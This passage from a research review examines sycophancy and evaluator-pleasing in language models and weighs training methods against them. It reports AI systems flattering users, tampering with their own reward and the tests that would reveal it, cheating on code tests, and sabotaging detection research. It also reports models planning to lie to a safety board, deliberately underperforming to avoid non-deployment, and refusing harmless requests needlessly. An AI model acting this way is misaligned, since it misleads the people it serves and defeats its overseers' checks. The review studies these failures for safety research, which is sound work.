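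| Pattern puzzles | Trick questions that people often get wrong | 13% | 100% |
| Mathematics | Obeying despite a reward offered for disobeying | 46% | 92% |
| Programming | Rejecting common misconceptions | 59% | 94% |
| Pattern puzzles | Rejecting answers that repeat a user's mistake | 94% | 97% |

The apparently good sycophancy result in the last row depended on the training data. When the same model trained on a broader, more ordinary mixture of general instructions and exam questions, its accuracy on that test works out at about 42%, worse than guessing.

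Clymer and colleagues found that the models tended to prefer responses that resembled internet text. The models made many of the same mistakes as a model with no extra training that picked the more probable response. Most of the training labels were right, so these failures probably didn't come from learning to tell evaluators what they want to hear.

The larger models did better on tests that merely differed from their training, but on average they did no better on the tests for bad habits. This is weak evidence against the premise that other failures shrink with scale, because the models date from 2023 and ranged only from 3 to 30 billion parameters.

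In the experiment most relevant to evaluator-pleasing, researchers mixed a few examples from the test into the training data. Accuracy on the test about users' mistakes rose dramatically when 6 of the 650 training examples came from that test. Another habit, choosing the shorter response, was much harder to remove. The researchers trained a model on pairs in which the better response was always the shorter one, then tested it on pairs in which the better response was longer. The model kept choosing by length even when 10% of its training examples contradicted the habit. By then it made almost no errors in training, so it may have memorised the exceptions.

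The difference may be that the training data did little to encourage the model to repeat users' mistakes, whereas choosing the shorter response still worked for 90% of the training pairs. Evaluator-pleasing resembles the length habit because it keeps getting high scores on nearly all the questions that the developers haven't corrected, so six corrections may be far too few.

### Making truth independent of the user's opinion

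In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) built a large set of separating cases for user sycophancy. They turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into true or false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. They then added an invented user who agreed or disagreed with each claim regardless of whether it was true. A model that follows the user's opinion gets many questions wrong that it would get right by ignoring that opinion.

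The team trained four versions of Google's Flan-PaLM, with 8 to 540 billion parameters, on these examples and some ordinary instruction data. The training took little compute (20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model). Afterwards, the models matched users' views on politics, philosophy and language research 4.7% to 10.0% less often, although those questions have no correct answer and the training included nothing like them.

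The effect was much larger on false sums. Before the training, the three larger models rejected a claim such as 1 + 1 = 956446 almost every time, but they tended to accept it if the user, introduced as a mathematics professor, agreed with it. Afterwards, they rejected such claims almost every time, whatever the user thought. The smallest model accepted them every time. Wei and colleagues did not test true sums with a user's opinion attached, because the models could not reliably recognise true sums without one.

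This is strong evidence that the right data can remove a form of sycophancy, and that the correction can generalise to a new subject. But answers were scored against the datasets' labels, not by the user, so a model that had learned to give whatever answer the datasets' compilers would approve would also have stopped following the user.

The method also requires both the model and the developers to know whether each claim is true, which limits its use against evaluator-pleasing. The team removed every claim that the model got wrong when no user gave an opinion, because a model can't learn that truth is independent of opinion from claims whose truth it doesn't know. One of the models with 62 billion parameters was nearly perfect on the false sums with this filter and behaved erratically without it. The developers had to know the truth to write the labels, so they can't make examples from claims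 whose truth only the model knows.

### Catching a model in a contradiction

Later work has tested a wider range of dishonest behaviour. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) used varied settings in which models make statements they believe to be false. Of the methods studied, prompting models to be honest and fine-tuning them on general examples that discourage deception worked best.

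A reviewer of several papers on training for honest self-reports noted that one set of training data raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52% across five settings unlike those in training. According to the reviewer, such training works only if it includes situations where the model would otherwise be dishonest. The likelihood calculation predicts this, since examples on which the model is already honest don't favour either policy.

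Researchers at Anthropic have described a way to find such situations in bulk. They built 12 settings that push models towards dishonesty and collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. In one type of test, they asked the model a factual question neutrally, then put it under pressure and checked whether it contradicted its first answer. Nobody has to know the right answer, so the test could work on questions that developers can't check.

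This test catches only dishonesty that changes with the pressure. A model trained to repeat its evaluators' misconception whenever the subject comes up will give the same false answer in both conditions and pass. Training a model to be consistent, which a later section covers, has the same weakness.

### Training on rare, high-stakes decisions

*Broadening the training set for alignment*, a forum post, proposes adding the decisions that developers worry about most to the training data. It compares the problem to teaching a neural network to recognise forks. A network that has seen forks with three, four and five tines, in every sort of light, may still fail on one with six. More varied lighting wouldn't help, because the missing variety is in the number of tines.

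Similarly, training a chatbot on more small tasks may not prepare it for a different kind of decision. The post suggests generating many varied scenarios. In one, for instance, a user argues convincingly that the model should copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. In another, the model realises it could influence people to run the world in ways nearly everyone would prefer. Developers would vary both the kinds of decision and details that shouldn't matter, such as the setting and text length. These scenarios could make up a small part of the training.

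The author doesn't claim that this would solve alignment, and notes that little research has tested it directly. Training a model to conclude that it is a helpful assistant could fail if the rest of its training rewarded something else, because a model that reasons well might notice the conflict and settle on a different goal. The new scenarios would also need more reliable evaluators to discourage models from telling evaluators what they want to hear.

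Commenters also objected that unusual scenarios look like tests. One understood that Anthropic had tried something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had made the model more aware of being tested. The post's author agreed that this seemed to have backfired, but hoped that more examples in more varied settings would help. The author also thought that models probably distinguish between being honest in general and being honest when someone could tell if they weren't, so training could strengthen only the second.

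If a model can recognise the cases that separate honesty from pleasing the evaluator, it can be honest on those and please the evaluator everywhere else. It would then fit the true labels as well as an honest model does, and also earn the points an honest model loses when the evaluator makes predictable errors. Developers can make these cases harder to recognise by taking them from ordinary use and checking them more thoroughly than usual. That could work for questions about nutrition or computer code, but ordinary users rarely give a chatbot a realistic chance to escape its developer's control, so ordinary use supplies few cases of that kind.

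## Whether seeking approval spreads into worse conduct

The failures described so far are mostly false or flattering answers. If learning to give such answers also led a model to cheat on programming tests or deceive its developers, pleasing evaluators would account for many more of the failures that persist as models grow.

A model that raters have taught to agree with people's politics might start praising their poems as well, which would be the same habit on a new subject. It might find new ways to raise its score, such as editing the tests that grade its code. Or it might sabotage its developers' research when doing so doesn't raise its score. A model that pursues high scores could be expected to praise poems or edit tests, since both can raise its score. Sabotage that no evaluator would approve needs another explanation, even if training on flattery triggered it.

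### Flattery on new subjects

Sycophancy carries over from one subject to another. When Wei and colleagues trained models to ignore users' opinions about the labels in public datasets, most of the models also stopped endorsing false sums.

Sycophantic agreement can also pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that models trained by direct preference optimisation picked up the habit from the teacher models that generated their training data. If the preferred answers come from a more agreeable teacher than the rejected ones, the student can learn to be more agreeable.

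This data is only loosely "neutral", because it came from real post-training pipelines and may still have contained some references to agreement. The effect may also be small in some pipelines, since preference training barely changed Olmo's agreement with users in Yang and colleagues' tests. A student model may copy its teacher's manner without learning anything about what evaluators approve of.

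### From political flattery to altering the reward

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tested whether flattery leads to new ways of gaming a score. They trained an Anthropic assistant on a series of tasks in which it could earn more by gaming the evaluation than by doing the job. It could do this in the earliest task by matching a user's political views, and in a later one by marking unfinished checklist items as complete. They then gave it a task it had never trained on, in which it could edit the code that calculated its own reward.

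The model altered its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about 1 in 730. In 7 of those cases, it also changed the tests that would have revealed the edit. A model trained only to be helpful, without the series of tasks, never altered its reward in 100,000 attempts. If that model's true rate were 3 in 100,000, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no cases. So the tasks probably raised the rate at least 45-fold, but the behaviour was still very rare.

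Rare behaviour matters more during training than in a single conversation, because reinforcement learning makes it more common if it is rewarded. At a tampering rate of 1 in 730, one attempt at each of the roughly 105,000 prompts in Olmo's reinforcement learning would produce about 144 cases. This estimate assumes that every prompt gives the model a chance to edit its own reward, which ordinary prompts do not.

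It is less clear how much of the tampering came from flattery. Wang and colleagues describe the results as an escalation, in which success at easy kinds of gaming made later kinds more likely. But editing a checklist is much more like editing a reward than agreeing about politics is.

Denison and colleagues also retrained the model not to game the early tasks. It then tampered less often, which suggests that gaming and tampering have something in common, but it did not stop. The remaining tampering might have come from the later tasks, or the model might have learned to behave well only on the tasks used in retraining.

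The researchers designed the tasks to reward gaming and put the reward code where the model could reach it. Their experiment is good evidence that a model can go from minor gaming to tampering, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens in a company's ordinary training.

### Flattery and cheating at code

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained small language models to get high scores from a fixed reward model while evading a detector that looked for exploitation. Some models learned sycophancy, and others learned to cheat on programming tasks, for instance by writing the expected outputs into the code instead of solving the problem. The team then tested each model on the behaviour it hadn't been trained on, to see whether either behaviour led to the other.

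| Behaviour tested | Before training | After training on the other behaviour | After ordinary reinforcement learning on the same behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, such as dropping a correct answer when the user disagrees | 36.2% | 58.7% | 71.8% |
| Cheating on programming tasks | 4.2% | 28.3% | 60.8% |

The last column is for Llama 2 7B, which started from the same rates. Compared with that model, training on code raised sycophancy about three fifths as much as training on sycophancy did, and training on sycophancy raised cheating about two fifths as much as training on code did.

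These are large effects, but the researchers had deliberately trained the models to exploit the reward model and avoid getting caught. Sycophancy may also have risen because cheating on code throughout training made the models worse at holding on to facts, and so more likely to give in to users. The rate of giving in would look the same whether or not this was the cause.

Results from detectors that read a reward model's internal activity suggest that sycophancy and padding look similar inside the model, while cheating at code looks different. A detector trained on sycophancy could recognise answers padded to look thorough, and the reverse also held. Given one genuine answer and one exploit, either detector ranked them correctly about three quarters of the time. Detectors trained on code and tested on the other behaviours, or the reverse, were right only 55–62% of the time, where guessing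 would give 50%.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) has stronger evidence that sycophancy and reward hacking are separate habits. Training models to be more consistent reduced reward hacking but increased sycophancy. If a general tendency to seek approval had produced both, they should have risen or fallen together. The paper's explanation is that reward hacks tend to be narrow and brittle because they exploit particular test cases, while agreeing with the user works almost anywhere. As support, it reports that two models of different sizes behaved much more alike on the sycophancy prompts than on the reward-hacking ones. However, the increase in sycophancy was strongest in base models and nearly absent in models already trained to follow instructions, so the two behaviours may not diverge in the same way in assistants.

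Cheating seems to spread more readily to other kinds of cheating. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that models that had learned to cheat in its test environment also cheated on HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises. They cheated less often on harder problems from LeetCode, perhaps because the cheats were more difficult to carry out.

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a broader set of experiments, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026. The researchers built four training games, each with a loophole:

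- Models reported whether their own answers were correct, and only occasional audits checked them.
- Models wrote summaries and earned points for sharing short word sequences with a reference text, whether or not the summary was any good.
- Models submitted code in a file that also contained their score, which they could change.
- Models received harmful and harmless requests in different writing styles, and could learn to behave safely only when the style suggested a test.

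IBM's article reports that nearly all the models learned to cheat without being told to. After learning one exploit, models were generally better at others or found them faster. Training a second model on a cheating model's output made the second model cheat more too. The article gives no rates for any of this, so it doesn't show whether the spread was large or barely noticeable.

The self-grading game is the closest of the four to evaluator-pleasing. When audits were rare, models learned to report that their answers were correct whether or not they were, as expected from the earlier arithmetic about audits. The other exploits depend on particular weaknesses in a scoring system, and a model could learn several of them as separate tricks.

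### Following whatever the grader rewards

A model that has learned only specific tricks for pleasing graders should do poorly with a grader whose preferences are unfamiliar. If it has instead learned a general policy of finding out what its grader rewards and doing that, new information about the grader should be enough to change its behaviour.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can learn a general policy of seeking approval. They trained a model on invented documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also began exploiting errors that it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting, as though it had learned to do whatever reward models like.

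This is the clearest demonstration that pleasing an evaluator can extend to preferences outside the training rewards, but the researchers set out to create this behaviour so that other teams could practise finding a model's hidden objective. The model learned from the documents which errors to exploit. In ordinary training, it would have to infer its evaluator's errors from scores or pretraining data.

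Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked for a similar policy in a model that nobody had trained to exploit reward models. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at several points during reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents with opposite claims. In one set, graders rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while another authority preferred ordinary loops. The other set reversed these preferences. The authority might be the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European regulation. The main measure was:

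*grader gap = share of comprehensions when graders prefer them − share of comprehensions when graders prefer loops*

If a model uses comprehensions 70% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second, the gap is 50 points. The competing authority matters because a model might otherwise treat graders' preferences as users' preferences. A model that followed the user over the grader would have a negative gap.

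The grader gap tended to grow between the early and late versions of o3. The gaps stayed comparatively small when the documents put two other authorities in conflict, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership. So the model had become more responsive to graders rather than to authority in general.

The team then repeated the experiment with honesty in place of coding style. Some documents said graders rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and others said the reverse. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete the task. What the model had read about graders affected whether it kept its promise much more in the late version of o3 than in the early version. The same happened in a test where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

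This result matters for the larger argument because the same belief about graders influenced two behaviours that have little in common, lying to a supervisor and choosing a coding style. It also suggests that a model may be honest in a test only because it expects the test to reward honesty. But the setting was artificial, since the documents stated the grader's preferences much more plainly than training normally would. The company's later safety training might also have reduced the effect.

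Learning to cheat can strengthen this responsiveness to graders. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, one of OpenAI's open models, to reward hack. Højmark and colleagues measured a grader gap of 86 points for this version, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed far less in a reward-hacking version of another model, Kimi K2.5. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can cheat through a fixed habit, such as skipping difficult tests, without taking account of its grader's preferences.

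They also trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to be sycophantic, one towards users, one towards graders and one towards OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version sided with the authority it had been trained to please. They ran this experiment to check the measurement, but it also shows that a model can be broadly sycophantic towards users and still side with them against a grader. User sycophancy is therefore not enough to show that a model will pursue scores by other means.

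OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examined the reasoning that o3 wrote out before acting. During training to improve its abilities, o3 wrote more and more about how its tasks were scored and monitored. In alignment tests, the share of cases in which it wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. In one task, a safety board asked for a copy of answers the model had given privately. The model wrote "they can't check. So we can lie", then considered whether a hidden evaluation would compare the two sets of answers.

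Even so, OpenAI observed very little successful reward hacking in the training environments over this period. It found no sign that the model had adopted a generally malicious character, although the model often misbehaved in some tests. A model can evidently pay much more attention to graders without cheating more or becoming malicious. The model may have cheated so little partly because the environments offered few opportunities.

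Later training had mixed effects. In the test about falsifying reports, misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and reasoning about grading fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not tell whether the model had become honest for good reasons or had only stopped writing down its thoughts about grading. In another test, where the model learned that a high score would prevent its deployment, the rate at which it deliberately did badly rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. This kind of gaming lowers the score, so a simple drive for high scores doesn't explain it.

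### Misconduct that no evaluator would approve

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported more alarming results in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They used invented documents or prompts to tell a pretrained model about several ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the program before any test could fail. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training of Claude, choosing tasks on which these cheats would work.

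Once the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways unrelated to the tests. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it used tools. Researchers call this kind of spread from a narrow fault to broad misconduct "emergent misalignment".

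The training environments were realistic, and sabotage in 12% of cases is a large effect. But the researchers had told the model about the cheats. They also started with a model that cheated on automatic tests, not one that flattered people or gave false answers a person would approve. Their work is often relevant to pleasing evaluators, but it doesn't show that a model trained to please people will go on to sabotage research.

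The effect has been hard to reproduce consistently. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families. When prompts described the cheats, all four models learned to use them, despite instructions not to. When information about the cheats came only from documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

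The resulting misconduct varied much more. The table gives the range across the runs for which Golechha and colleagues list detailed results. For hints in the prompt, they list these results only for the worst runs.

| How models learned of the cheats | Average misconduct score | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Hints in the prompt | 4.0–6.4% | 4–27% |
| Invented documents | 5.7–12.8% | 15–65% |
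| Both | 2.3–14.8% | 0–71% |

GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model, misbehaved only slightly more after learning to cheat from hints, and it misbehaved less after training with both hints and documents. The documents made two of the four models misbehave more before any reinforcement learning began, so some of the misconduct may have come from reading about reward hacking rather than doing it.

A single test accounts for most of the higher scores. The model acts as a trading assistant and learns that its firm will expand AI trading if one more human manager breaks the rules. It can frame a manager by inventing a violation. No honest evaluator would approve of that, but the expansion would also improve the AI's returns. A model that had learned to chase a measured result might treat returns as another score, so framing a manager does not necessarily show general malice.

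Real misconduct can have a similar motive. OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how they were being scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR).

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the spread more clearly in Llama 3.3 70B. The model was trained on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and the prompt described the available cheats. Misconduct increased as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. The increase nearly vanished when the prompt presented cheating as acceptable, a method covered in the next section. The study used one model in one environment, with explicit hints, but the comparison between runs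 makes it likely that learning to cheat caused the increase.

The rest of the experiment helps explain why cheating might lead to unrelated misconduct. Jose and Stastny wrote about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. After training on them, the model spoke well of reward hacking and defended this view in debate. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for runs without the documents.

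Jose and Stastny suspect that pretraining had already taught the model to associate reward hacking with bad conduct, and that the documents strengthened this association despite their favourable message. They also gave the model documents claiming that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences. When this model learned to cheat, its answers to ethical questions relied more on consequences. Learning to cheat had no such effect without those documents.

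The misconduct that spreads from cheating therefore seems to depend partly on what a model associates with cheats. A model that frames a colleague because it has come to act like a bad character is not trying to please anyone, so its misconduct shouldn't count as evaluator-pleasing even if bad scoring led to it. The same explanation leaves the effects of training on flattery uncertain. A model's pretraining text may link flatterers with insincerity or ambition more than with sabotage, and none of these experiments tested which associations training on flattery would bring out.

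## Training methods meant to reward honesty rather than approval

Developers can also change what training rewards, instead of adding data or enlarging the model. Such a method works against the habit of pleasing evaluators if it rewards the honest answer in cases where evaluators would prefer a different one. If it only replaces one fallible judge with another, the model can learn to please the new judge.

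### Taking agreement out of the reward

Shapira and colleagues, whose tilting formula predicts how training magnifies a preference for agreement, also propose a remedy. When a user's belief is false, developers subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses it:

*corrected reward = r − λA*

As before, A is 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that doesn't. The aim is to stop training from making the model agree with false beliefs more often than it did at the start, while changing as little else as possible. The penalty that achieves this is:

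*λ = (1/β) × log(average of e^(βr) over agreeing answers / average of e^(βr) over correcting answers)*

Both averages are over the starting model's answers, and λ is 0 if the formula gives a negative number.

In the earlier example, agreement earned 0.5 more reward than correction, so the penalty is 0.5. At β = 4, the model then endorses the false belief 30% of the time instead of 76%, which is the same rate as before reinforcement learning. The penalty cancels the sycophancy that reinforcement learning would have added but doesn't reduce what was already there.

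Penalising agreement can also leave the model with worse falsehoods. In another of the earlier examples, 27% of the starting model's answers agreed unpersuasively and 3% agreed persuasively, and training at β = 2 raised total agreement from 30% to 71%. A penalty of about 0.86 brings the total back to 30%, but persuasive falsehoods then make up 29% of all answers. This happens because the penalty treats both kinds of agreement alike, so the raters' preference for the persuasive kind still affects training.

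Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and then picked the highest-scoring of several replies. This made the chosen replies less sycophantic.

This method rewards honesty when it conflicts with approval, but only where somebody has established that the user is wrong. A developer who couldn't tell whether the user was wrong would have to penalise all agreement. With a penalty of 0.5 and β = 4, a model's rate of agreement with true claims would then fall from 90% to 55%, unless something else in the reward favoured the truth. The method also needs a detector for agreement, which is hard to recognise when a reply endorses a belief only by choosing which facts to mention. Shapira and colleagues warn that a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit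 its mistakes.

### The same answer with and without the user's opinion

In consistency training, developers record the model's answer to a plain question, add an irrelevant cue such as the user's opinion, and train the model to give the recorded answer anyway. They don't have to decide whether the user is right. If the recorded answer is that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the model learns to give it even to a user who thinks the capital is Sydney.

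*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compares two versions of the method. One trains the model's written answers to match, and the other trains its activations to match, meaning the numbers it computes internally while processing the prompt. Matching the answers gave better protection against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Matching the activations barely changed how often the model refused harmless requests.

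According to a research proposal reproduced in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the first version raised Gemma 2 2B's score for avoiding sycophancy from 48.9 to about 62. The small Google model was trained on its own answers to the plain questions, and its score on a test of general knowledge almost didn't change.

When a user's opinion makes the honest answer differ from the one the user would approve of, the method rewards honesty as long as the model's answer without that opinion was honest. Like the test for whether a model contradicts itself under pressure, it can't correct a falsehood that the model tells everyone. It even trains the model to stand by the falsehood when a user correctly disputes it. In the experiments described earlier, the method also made base models more sycophantic.

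Chen and colleagues report a training method for reducing deception. They found that Gemma 2 2B often contradicted its own beliefs when a prompt offered it a tip for a pleasing answer or contained a false statement for it to continue. The training data included pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, such as one naming Sydney as Australia's capital and another naming Canberra. The model had to correct the false statement and continue from the true one, so it couldn't succeed by contradicting everything.

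This closed 82% of the gap between the model's original scores and perfect ones. The improvement was smaller in open-ended conversations, where another model invented situations that might tempt the trained model to lie. The winning method lowered the deception score in these conversations from 7.5 to 5.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. A method from the middle of the rankings scored 5.4, so the winner's better test results brought no measurable improvement here. The methods may have become too closely fitted to the tests, but Chen and colleagues also suggest that models this small may have a limited capacity for good behaviour.

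### Sycophancy in the automated-researcher study

The deception result comes from a larger study that researchers at Anthropic, its fellowship programme and UC Berkeley published in August 2026. They asked whether AI agents could find ways to reduce ten alignment failures, including sycophancy, which they defined as giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth.

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a method, train a small open model for about 30 minutes and see its scores before trying again. The agents shared their results, but could not use training answers written by themselves or by any larger model. Chen and colleagues measured progress on each test as:

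*gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)*

They combined the tests for each failure using a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any one test shows no improvement.

On sycophancy, the best method closed 26.4% of the gap for Qwen3.5-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model. It used activation steering, in which researchers find a direction in the model's activations that separates sycophantic answers from others, then push the activations away from the sycophantic side. The agents then trained the original model to match a steered copy's probabilities for each next word. Steering doesn't require a judge to approve the model's answers, but people or programs still have to label the examples that define the direction.

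When the researchers limited the agents to ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, the best method closed only 6.0% of the gap. Giving the agents more freedom to create examples didn't help, but letting them train the model to match probabilities raised the figure to 18.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, and both are somewhat exaggerated because they are the best of many noisy scores.

The 26.4% is a geometric mean of very different results. The winning method closed 67.7% of the gap on giving users feedback about their work and 33.3% on judging personal disputes. The only other sycophancy test listed concerns factual answers, where the method must have closed only about 8% of the gap to produce that mean. On these figures, the training did much more to reduce flattery than to stop the model from accepting factual mistakes.

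The winner also did better than the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, in which users built false assumptions into their questions over several turns. So the model had learned more than how to pass the original tests. It could easily have failed to generalise, as other experiments in the study show. In one, agents worked against a single test of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model is processing. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test, but results on two related tests changed by −11.9% and 2.0%. The single test served as another evaluator, and the method that did best on it didn't carry over to the related tests.

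Some of the agents also tried to please their own evaluator. A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Others copied a test's format into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods that the study reports as successes came from these attempts, but the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

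The approach also worked on a much more capable model. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best solution used about 2,400 examples. It scored 65% in an audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. The combined score doesn't show how much of the improvement was in sycophancy.

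### Stubbornness and needless refusals

A model can avoid giving in to users by never changing its answers. It will then do well on a test where every user is wrong, but will be less useful to people who have a good reason to correct it.

A good model should keep a right answer when a user challenges it and change a wrong one when given evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured these two behaviours separately in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. If a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. If the first answer was wrong, the model received a reference note supporting the right one.

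They trained four open models by direct preference optimisation. Some training taught a model only to resist unsupported pressure, and some also taught it to accept evidence. The table gives some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B. A fall in the third column or a rise in the last is an improvement.

| Test | Training | Change in giving in without evidence (points) | Change in accepting evidence (points) |
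|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about lesser-known people and things | Resist pressure | −41.9 | +9.6 |
| Fact checking | Resist pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 |
| Fact checking | Both | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Mathematical reasoning | Resist pressure | −25.9 | −18.3 |
| Mathematical reasoning | Both | +11.1 | +7.3 |

On fact checking, training the model only to resist pressure reduced its willingness to accept evidence by more than it increased its resistance. Training it both to resist pressure and to accept evidence removed this loss, but made it more likely to give in on mathematics. After the combined training, Llama 3.1 improved at both skills on three of the four tests, while Qwen3 8B, which rarely gave in to begin with, improved at both on only one. Training Qwen3 8B only to resist pressure made it give in more on all four tests.

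Giving in and accepting evidence may be hard to separate because models produce the two behaviours in similar ways. Ma and colleagues found that both involve many of the same internal components, and that their steering directions point partly the same way. Steering a model away from giving in therefore also steers it away from accepting evidence. Removing the shared part of the directions before steering helped modestly on one test, and more for some models than others.

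*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports a similar pattern across models and across methods for reducing sycophancy. For half of its questions, the model had first answered wrongly and the user gave the right answer. Open-weight models that adopted users' mistakes more often also adopted their corrections more often, with a correlation of 0.90. A lower sycophancy score may therefore mean only that a model changes its answers less often in response to users. To count as more honest, the model should get better at telling good reasons from bad ones.

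Chen and colleagues found that needless refusal was another drawback. In a separate experiment, twelve agents spent a week trying to improve GLM-4-32B, a larger open model, on ten safety measures at once. The best solution that passed all the checks closed 16.7% of the gap on a measure of sycophancy and encouraging delusions. The highest-scoring solution overall closed 64.5%, but the researchers rejected it because it refused harmless requests more often than the original model. They rejected 73 solutions in total, 69 of them for that reason.

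The main experiments on small models had no such check for refusals. They tested for damage to general knowledge, mathematics and the ability to follow instructions. Instruction-following scores fell with all ten winning methods, though always within the margin of error. A model that had become cold or needlessly argumentative could have passed all three tests, so they are weak evidence that the models stayed warm.

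### Paying a model to admit its faults

OpenAI's "confessions" method adds a separate reward for admitting faults. After answering, the model reports whether it followed its instructions and where it cut corners. A grader scores this report for honesty, and an admission does not reduce the reward for the answer.

Suppose a model writes the expected outputs into its code instead of solving the problem, then reports on its work. If a single score covers both the code and the report, disclosing the hard-coded outputs would lower that score. If the report has a separate reward for honesty, the model can keep its points for the code and gain more by disclosing them. This removes an incentive to hide the fault, but does nothing by itself to stop the model from cheating again.

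The grader still has to determine whether the model's report is true. A grader might accept a report only if it matches the grader's own findings. If that grader detects 60% of shortcuts, a model that took one is rewarded 60% of the time for admitting it and 40% of the time for denying it, so training favours honesty. If the grader detects only 30%, training favours denial. The grader could instead accept every admission, but the model could then earn reward by admitting to faults it didn't have.

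Confessions should therefore help most with faults that are hard to find but easy to check once pointed out. For example, a grader who is told which line of code contains the expected outputs can look at that line. Popular misconceptions are much harder to check. If a model gives one as its answer and then confesses that it is false, a grader who shares the misconception will mark the confession as wrong. In such cases, the model can still do better by pleasing the grader than by being honest.

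### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Developers who use inoculation prompting expect training to sometimes reward bad behaviour, and they try to limit what the model learns from it. During training, they add an instruction to the prompt that requests the behaviour or says it is acceptable. They later remove the instruction, hoping that the model has learned to behave badly on request rather than as a general habit.

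This nearly stopped misconduct from spreading in Jose and Stastny's cheating experiment, but they didn't test whether it could also stop a model from telling people what they want to hear.

The earlier calculation about honest and evaluator-pleasing models suggests that it might. Each predictable error divided the odds of honesty by 32, because an honest model would rarely give the approved falsehood. Suppose the prompt is instead "Give the answer the grader will accept, even if it is wrong." A model that is normally honest but follows instructions would then give the approved falsehood too. The error is equally likely from either model, so the odds stay the same.

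Unlike correcting labels or penalising agreement with false claims, this method doesn't require developers to know which answers the grader gets wrong. But it only stops predictable grading errors from counting against honesty. It never rewards an honest answer when the grader would prefer a different one, so it depends on the model being honest by default once the instruction is gone. It also gives the model a lot of practice at predicting its grader. If the model then infers from other clues that it should please a grader, it may do so without being asked.

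### Helping the evaluator see more

Scalable oversight helps evaluators judge work they couldn't judge alone. For example, an AI assistant might look for errors in a long program or check the sources of a report. In debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. Rewarding each model for winning encourages it to expose the other's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues mention debate among the alternatives to ordinary human feedback that might avoid copying raters' biases.

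Debate favours honesty if lies are harder to defend than to expose. The evaluator in the earlier example made 300 predictable errors and 100 random ones in 10,000 questions. If an opposing model's arguments prevented 200 of the predictable errors, an honest model's score would rise from 96% to 98%. A model that predicted the evaluator's verdict after hearing both sides would still score 99%, so the advantage of pleasing the evaluator would shrink from three percentage points to one.

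Debate still has the simulation problem from the discussion of better labels, but its judge is harder to fool and so approves falsehoods in fewer cases. Debate could also make matters worse if one side won by being more persuasive, or if the truth took too long to explain. An opposing model also can't expose a mistake that it shares.

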